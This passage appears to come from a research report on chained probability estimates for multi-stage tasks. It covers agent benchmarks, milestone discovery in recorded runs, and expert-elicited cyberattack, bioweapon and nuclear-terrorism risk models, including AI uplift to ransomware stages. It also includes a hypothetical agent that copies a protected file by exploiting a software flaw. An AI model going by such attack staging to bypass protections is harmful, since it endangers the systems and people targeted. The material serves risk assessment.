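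OSWorld's checks examine the final state of the computer, but they missed valid alternative solutions in 8 of the 57 runs (14.0%). *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example from a corrected version of OSWorld. The instruction was ambiguous, and an agent added a spreadsheet column in position D, but the check looked only at column C. "Column C holds the new data" is a state, but only one of the acceptable solutions produces it. In the same study, one annotator found 37 wrongly failed runs and another found 35, with 34 in common. One cause was that agents had used typed commands instead of the graphical interface.

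These errors matter more when success is rare, because the 14.0% is a share of recorded failures. Suppose a benchmark records 60 successes in 100 runs, and 14% of the 40 failures are actually successes. The check then misses 5.6 of 65.6 successes, or about 9%. If the benchmark records only 5 successes, and 14% of the other 95 runs are actually successes, the check misses 13.3 of 18.3, or about 73%. An agent that rarely succeeds probably has a smaller share of hidden successes among its failures, but even a small share can outnumber the recorded successes.

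The audit's error rates are rough. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on which model or group did the labeling. WorkArena had 0 errors in 24, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 11.7% at 95% confidence. Dong and colleagues also looked only at runs recorded as failures, so they can't estimate how often the checks accept a run that failed. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) does support the direction of the error, finding that rule-based checks consistently reported lower success rates than experts did.

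### Finding candidate states in recorded runs

Instead of relying on annotators, an evaluator can look for states that successful runs have in common. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MileGPO*, do this automatically to train agents. When an agent learns only whether it succeeded at the end of a long task, it is hard to tell which of its steps helped. MileGPO gives credit for reaching promising intermediate states, which it finds as follows:

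1. The agent attempts the same task eight times, and the program records which runs succeed.
2. The program merges the runs into one graph. Each node is something the agent observed, such as a page, and each edge is a step that at least one run took.
3. Every state before the goal that a successful run visited becomes a candidate milestone, and the program gives it a score.
4. States that appear only in failed runs become candidate "traps" if several runs visit them or one run keeps returning to them.
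5. The program compares each step with the other steps that runs took from the same state. It also checks whether entering a candidate brought the agent closer to the goal. Candidates with this kind of support, or that appear in enough of the successes, get a higher score, and the others get a lower one.
6. During training, the agent gets credit for moving toward high-scoring milestones and loses credit for moving toward traps.

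The initial score of a state $v$ in step 3 is

$$S(v) = w_s \max\big(p(v)-p,\,0\big) + w_m\, m(v) + w_c\, C(v)$$

where $p$ is the success rate of all the runs, $p(v)$ is the success rate of those that visit $v$, $m(v)$ is the share of successful runs that visit $v$, and $C(v)$ measures how well connected $v$ is in the graph. The three $w$ terms are weights. The difference $p(v)-p$ is the state's lift, and $m(v)$ is its coverage.

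For an evaluator, lift and coverage answer different questions. Suppose four of eight runs at a shopping task succeed:

| State | Successful runs that visit it | Failed runs that visit it | Lift | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's home page is open | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 points | 100% |
| The price filter is on | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50 points | 75% |
| The right product's page is open | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 30 points | 100% |

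The price filter has the highest lift, but one run succeeded without it, so it is not required. The home page may be required, but every run reaches it, so it does not help divide the task. Only the product page could be both required and useful as a milestone.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained agent succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for an earlier method that gave credit only for getting closer to the goal. When they gave all selected candidates equal weight and skipped the later checks, the success rate fell to 89.7%. Visiting a state on the way to success is therefore weak evidence that the state matters.

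The comparison in step 5 doesn't show that a state is required either. Qian and colleagues note that its result is "not a causal-effect estimate". The agent chooses its own steps, so runs that take a particular step may already have been going better. Even if a step improves the agent's chances, it may be optional, like the price filter.

The graph also includes only steps that some run took, so a state can be on every path in it and still be avoidable if no run took a route around it. A required condition can also be missed, because each node is a specific observation. For example, "the right product is in the cart" may be true on several pages, none of which appears in every successful run. An evaluator would have to group these pages before calculating the coverage.

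### How much a perfect record proves

A single success that skips a state proves that the state is not required, provided that the logs are accurate. If every recorded success passes through it, the evaluator can only put an upper bound on the bypass share. The formula for the bypass share $b$ is the same as for a series of failures, but here $n$ counts only independent successful full runs:

$$b_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

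So if all $n$ successes passed through the state, the bypass share is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence.

| Successes, all through the state | Upper bound on the bypass share | $3/n$ | Highest ratio of true probability to chained estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 1.35 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.01 |

The last column assumes that the chained estimate has no other errors. Ten successes are enough to show that bypasses make it at most 26% too low, but an evaluator with that many doesn't need a chained estimate. The bound is more useful for deciding whether to reuse a milestone in later tests, but its conditions become a problem there.

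The successes must be independent. If ten runs share notes from an earlier attempt, they may all copy the same route and provide little more evidence than one run would. The evaluator must also choose the state before looking at the successes. Suppose a task has 100 optional states, each of which appears in half of all successes, independently of the others. With four successes, about six of these states would appear in all four by chance. An evaluator who finds a candidate by searching recorded runs therefore needs new runs to test it.

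### Different agents and tasks without a success

The bound applies only to the agent and setting that produced the successes. Suppose an older model copies a protected file in 5% of runs and always uses a working password. After 2,000 runs, the evaluator has about 100 successes and a bound of 3% on the bypass share. A newer model might copy the file with a password in 10% of runs and by exploiting a software flaw, without a password, in another 30%. Its bypass share would be 75%, and a chained estimate based on the password would put its success rate at 10% instead of the true 40%. The older model's record was accurate, but it contained no bypasses because that model couldn't exploit the flaw.

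New tools can have the same effect, since an agent that can go directly to an address may easily skip a page it would have to pass through if it could only click. Aghzal and colleagues tested some agents that could only click, type, select and hover, and others that could also search Google or go directly to an address. With the larger set of tools, 16.7% of the main model's actions were outside the website named in the task. In one case, an agent looked for information on Wikipedia instead of the sports site ESPN.

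If no run has succeeded, $n$ is zero and there is no bound. MileGPO has the same limit, since a group of eight failures gives it no candidate milestones. Failed runs can show where an agent gets stuck, but not whether it had to take that route. If all of an agent's attempts end before it has a password, the password may be required, or the agent may have overlooked an easier route.

Successful runs by human experts or a stronger model can still reveal a bypass. But if all of those runs passed through the state, the $3/n$ bound would apply only to the experts or the stronger model, because the agent under test might find a route they never tried.

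## Attack chains with probabilities supplied by experts

Analysts can't measure success rates for some attacks, because criminals don't publish their failed attempts and no evaluator can repeatedly watch a government attack real power stations. Instead, they ask experts how likely each stage is to succeed and multiply the answers. If the attacker can skip a stage, the product is too low, as it is with measured rates, but here there are no full runs to check it against.

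### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine such models from SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. Each model combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The attackers range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to a state that steals secrets with malware that keeps changing form. Expected annual damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success.

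The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at each tactic, with the tactics taken from MITRE's ATT&CK catalog. The researchers considered attack trees, which can show alternative routes, but decided against them because a tree describes one particular network, and no single network represents all small companies. A tree would also have needed more estimates than experts could supply.

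ATT&CK does not assume that an attack uses every tactic, so Murray and colleagues check each of the 14 tactics in the version they used. They apply the node-deletion test by judgment, leaving out a tactic if they see no clear way that failing at it would ruin the whole attack.

In their most detailed model, a group of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. The researchers leave out persistence (keeping long-term access) because many attackers now finish within a day. They also leave out credential access, which they consider useful but not essential and which overlaps with privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights). The table shows their estimates for attackers without useful help from AI.

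| Tactic | Most likely value (5th to 95th percentile) | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and resource development | 100% | The attack never starts |
| Initial access | 60% (25–90%) | The group has no way in |
| Execution | 50% (20–90%) | Its code never runs |
| Privilege escalation | 70% (25–90%) | It often gets no further than one machine |
| Discovery | 85% (70–95%) | It may miss backups and important servers |
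| Lateral movement | 65% (50–80%) | It can encrypt only a small part of the network |
| Collection | 90% (75–95%) | It has no data to threaten to publish |
| Command and control | 90% (80–100%) | It loses contact with its malware |
| Exfiltration | 85% (70–90%) | It cannot get the data out |
| Impact (encryption) | 80% (60–90%) | The company can carry on working |

The most likely values multiply to 6.4%. The researchers separately put the chance that the victim then pays at about 30%.

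Not all of these tactics are required in the same sense. A group must run its code to encrypt anything, but if it fails at discovery it can still encrypt machines blindly, and some victims might pay. Collection is required only because success in the model means "double extortion", both stealing and encrypting the data. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent a tactic that improves the attacker's chances without being strictly necessary.

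Such a mistake matters more when the stage's rate is low. If discovery were unnecessary and the other rates stayed the same, the true probability would be at most 1/0.85, or 1.18, times the product. For execution, the factor would be 2. A route that avoided execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement could raise the probability by a factor of 4.4.

### What each estimate takes for granted

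The product is correct only if each rate is conditional on success at all the earlier tactics. To make the questions easier, Murray and colleagues mention only the previous tactic. They argue that this gives the same overall probability because all the tactics are necessary. It also requires the expert to read "succeeded at the previous tactic" as "succeeded at everything so far".

Suppose half of all groups are skilled and always pass tactics 1 and 3, while the other half always fail both. Any group passes tactic 2 half the time, so the true success rate is 25%. An expert who considers only groups that have passed the first two tactics will estimate 100% for tactic 3, and multiplying the three probabilities will give the correct 25%. If the expert instead considers every group capable of passing tactic 2, the estimate for tactic 3 will be 50% and the product will be 12.5%.

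The model does avoid the problem of order. Each estimate covers every use of a tactic during the attack, so it doesn't matter whether the group moves between machines before or after it gains administrator rights. But an expert has to combine several uses of the same tactic in their head.

### Alternatives within a stage and other ways in

Where Murray and colleagues divide a tactic into techniques, they use one of three rules. Suppose technique A works 50% of the time and technique B works 40% of the time:

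- **AND:** The attacker needs both, so the tactic succeeds 50% × 40% = 20% of the time.
- **OR:** Either is enough and the attacker can try both, so the tactic succeeds 50% + 40% − 20% = 70% of the time.
- **CHOICE:** Either is enough but the attacker can try only one, so the tactic succeeds between 40% and 50% of the time.

The 70% assumes that the techniques fail independently. If the same security software blocks both, the true figure could be as low as 50%.

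The researchers often don't divide a tactic. For privilege escalation, they note that attackers may find an administrator's password on a machine or exploit a software flaw, but they give one estimate for the whole tactic. Like a state milestone, the expert's estimate then covers reaching a state by any means, so it can include techniques that nobody has listed.

Routes that avoid a whole tactic are not handled this way, because each model has only one path. The ransomware model also allows only one way in, exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing application. In a survey the researchers cite, 29% of ransomware incidents at companies with 100 to 250 employees began with an exploited flaw and 30% with stolen credentials. The researchers account for modeling only one way in by reducing the number of attackers. They estimate that 32 groups carry out this kind of ransomware attack and multiply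 by 0.29 to get about ten.

This model therefore excludes groups that log in with a stolen password rather than counting them as failures, much as a chain built for one route would exclude groups that took another. The total is complete only if another model covers the excluded groups. One of the nine models does follow criminals who steal and sell passwords, but it estimates only roughly what the buyers do next.

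The 29% is also a share of incidents, not of groups. Applying it to groups assumes that each group tries only one way in. A group that tries a stolen password after its exploit fails has a better chance than the model predicts.

Anterola and colleagues allow for alternative routes in their biological model, which has six stages from planning to evading detection. Attackers could obtain and spread an agent in several ways, so these two stages are OR-gates. They point out that treating either stage as a single route makes the product of the probabilities too low. But novices in their main scenario use a known agent, and they can skip the enhancement stage by leaving it unmodified. Another stage includes avoiding attribution, although an attacker who is caught afterward has still caused the harm. The paper assigns no probabilities to these stages, so their effect on the result is unknown.

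### Nine experts and five simulated ones

To estimate how AI changes the rates, Murray and colleagues held a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The questions used benchmark tasks as a scale for AI capability. For example, the experts estimated how likely the group would be to gain initial access if an AI system could solve a certain task that involves exploiting a real software flaw. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for ten factors at five levels of capability.

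This took so much work that the researchers did it only for the ransomware model. For the other eight, they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Small errors compound in a long chain, so if nine stage estimates were each 6% too low in relative terms, their product would be 43% too low.

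The researchers chose the stages before the nine experts gave their estimates, so the spread of answers reflects uncertainty about the success rates but not about whether an attacker needs every stage. An expert who thought AI would let attackers skip lateral movement could express this only by giving that stage a very high success rate.

To save the experts time, the researchers did not ask about stages with a baseline of 85% or more. Discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration meet this cutoff. If these four stay at their baseline values, the probability of completing the whole chain can't exceed 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85, or 59%, even if the attacker never fails at any other stage.

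### A chain that gives 8% and a range that gives 60%

Anterola and colleagues use SaferAI's baseline values in their own model of an attacker who takes over a company's network. They multiply the required phases together, which they call an AND-gate, and get

$$0.60\times0.50\times0.70\times0.65\times0.90\times0.85\times0.80\approx0.084$$

The paper also gives an estimate of 0.60, based on the newer Claude Mythos Preview completing AISI's range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It describes the two figures as estimates of the same quantity and notes that they differ about sevenfold, but does not explain why.

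Their harm calculation uses the probability of 0.60 and gives $18 billion a year in AI-enabled damage from the two kinds of attack. With 0.084, it would have given $2.5 billion. All the inputs are illustrative, but the choice between the two probabilities matters.

Bypasses could produce a gap like this. If they were the only cause, 86% of the completed runs would have to skip at least one of the seven phases. AISI has not published a count of skipped steps, so outsiders cannot rule this out, but the two figures also differ in several other ways. The table shows how much each change to the chain would shift the figure of 0.084.

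| Change to the chain | Product |
|---|---|
| Include SaferAI's values for discovery and command and control, which the chain leaves out | 0.064 |
| Remove encryption, which the range does not require | 0.10 |
| Add phishing as another way in, with a 40% success rate | 0.11 |
| Raise lateral movement to 0.80 and exfiltration to 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Make initial access certain | 0.14 |
| Make initial access and execution certain | 0.28 |
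| Use SaferAI's 95th-percentile value for every phase | 0.45 |
| Assume the strongest possible correlation between phases | 0.50 |

The most important difference is the attacker. SaferAI's baseline of 0.084 describes criminals who get no useful help from AI, while 0.60 is the success rate of an advanced AI agent. The seven rates that multiply to 0.084 have a geometric mean of 70%, and a mean of 93% would give 0.60. An agent moderately better than the criminals at each phase would therefore reach 0.60 without skipping any phases.

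The targets differ too. SaferAI's figures are averages over many companies, some of which have antivirus software that stops the attacker's code or backups that the attacker can't reach. The Last Ones always contains a working route and provides a fixed way in. Because the way in is fixed, Anterola and colleagues do not apply their OR-gate for initial access, which combines phishing with exploiting a flaw, to the range results. Adding phishing would raise the product only from 0.084 to 0.11.

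The goals also differ, since the stage values come from a ransomware attack and the range ends with the theft of data from a protected database. Anterola and colleagues note that lateral movement and exfiltration are the hard parts of the range, whereas in SaferAI's model, AI uplift is greatest in initial access and execution.

Correlation matters only if the experts did not fully condition on earlier success. They clearly did for some of SaferAI's rates, such as the one for lateral movement, which assumes the group already has administrator rights. If all the rates were instead averages over every attacker, the true probability of the whole chain succeeding could be as high as the lowest rate, 0.50.

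The 0.60 is uncertain, because six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from 0.26 to 0.88. A chain in which initial access and execution always succeed gives 0.28, which is inside that interval. The differences in attacker and target are therefore enough to explain the gap, though bypasses may also have contributed.

### Costly stages and required stages

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind also asked experts about the stages of an attack, but they asked what each stage would cost rather than how likely it was to succeed. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. The researchers converted working days to dollars at a rate of $500,000 a year. They call a stage a bottleneck if it accounts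 for at least 10% of an attack's cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The experts received a description of what the attackers had done at each stage and estimated the cost of doing it again. The study therefore takes each attack's route as given. It shows which parts of that route were expensive, but not whether a cheaper route would have led to the same result.

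The actions on objectives stage has the highest average cost in dollars, but only because of one outlier, the SolarWinds attack. By share of cost, the most expensive stage is weaponization, which includes writing the malware. Yet one of SaferAI's nine models describes a group of one to three people with about $10,000 who buy stolen passwords, so they don't need to develop an exploit to get in. They copy a company's data and threaten to publish it. If AI made malware free to develop, the average attack in Google's study would become about 36% cheaper, but this group would gain little. Their targets are easier than most of those in Google's thirteen cases, but the example shows that the most expensive stage of one attack may be unnecessary in another. Attackers also have the most to gain from avoiding an expensive stage.

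A required stage can be almost certain to succeed. In SaferAI's ransomware attack chain, the group cannot start without finding a company that has a vulnerable application, but the researchers put its chance of doing so at 100%, because any company's public-facing systems are open to scanning. The stage is still correctly required, but it has no effect on the product of the stage probabilities.

### Twenty barriers to a nuclear attack

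The risk of nuclear terrorism led to a similar dispute long before anyone tested AI agents. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), the political scientist John Mueller listed twenty barriers that terrorists would have to overcome to build and explode a nuclear bomb. With a 50% chance of overcoming each barrier, they would succeed about once in a million attempts, and with a one-in-three chance, about once in 3.5 billion.

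Matthew Bunn of Harvard had reached a very different figure in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). His illustrative inputs gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, or about 3.4% a year. His model multiplies fewer factors: the number of groups trying to get a weapon or nuclear material, how often they try, and the probabilities that they obtain it, turn it into a working bomb and deliver it. They might obtain it through theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, the black market or a state.

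Mueller's figure is for a single attempt and Bunn's is for a decade, but the number of attempts does not explain the difference, because at one in a million per attempt it would take about 360,000 attempts to reach a 29% chance.

Mueller's barriers mostly follow one imagined plot, in which terrorists steal highly enriched uranium with help from insiders, smuggle it abroad, build a bomb in a secret workshop and smuggle the bomb to its target. Some parts of the plot are required states, but others are specific to that route.

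| Stage | Does every nuclear attack need it? |
|---|---|
| The group corrupts insiders at a nuclear site | No, it might use force, buy the material or get it from a state |
| The group holds enough fissile material for a bomb | Yes, and a stolen or donated bomb already contains it |
| Hired smugglers take the material across a border | No, the group might get the material in the target country |
| Specialists build a bomb in a secret workshop | No, the group might get a finished weapon |
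| The group has a bomb that works | Yes |
| The bomb is at the target | Yes |

Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. "Holds enough fissile material" is a good state milestone because all four of Bunn's ways to obtain the material lead to it, and much of the work still remains afterward. Bunn's model is closer to a chain of required states, with an OR-gate for acquisition, where any one of the four ways is enough.

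The best reply to Mueller is that his product is the chance that one plot succeeds, while the risk includes every plot that could work. A group can also change its plan when it meets an obstacle. The twenty barriers are also not independent, because a group with the skill and discipline to pass the first ten probably has a better than even chance at each of the rest. If that chance were 95%, the odds of passing all twenty would improve from one in a million to about one in 1,700.

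Mueller's side can also fairly reply that replacing several steps with one broad state does not make the steps any easier. "Has a bomb that works" is a single factor in a formula, but a group that builds its own bomb has to recruit specialists, find equipment and stay hidden. An expert who sees only the short description may forget how much can go wrong. The other ways of getting a bomb may also be so unlikely that they add little to the total probability. Bunn's inputs were judgments, since there had been no nuclear terrorist attacks from which to estimate them.

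With guessed probabilities, the result can depend on the number of stages, even if every stage is required. Both replies point to this weakness, which measured probabilities don't have. If an evaluator splits a required stage in two and measures both halves correctly, the product stays the same. But an expert who gives every stage 50% gets about one in a million from twenty barriers and one in 32 from five broader ones.

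The absence of an attack since 2006 is only weak evidence about the size of the risk. Even if the risk were 29% per decade, there would be about a 50% chance of two decades without an attack.
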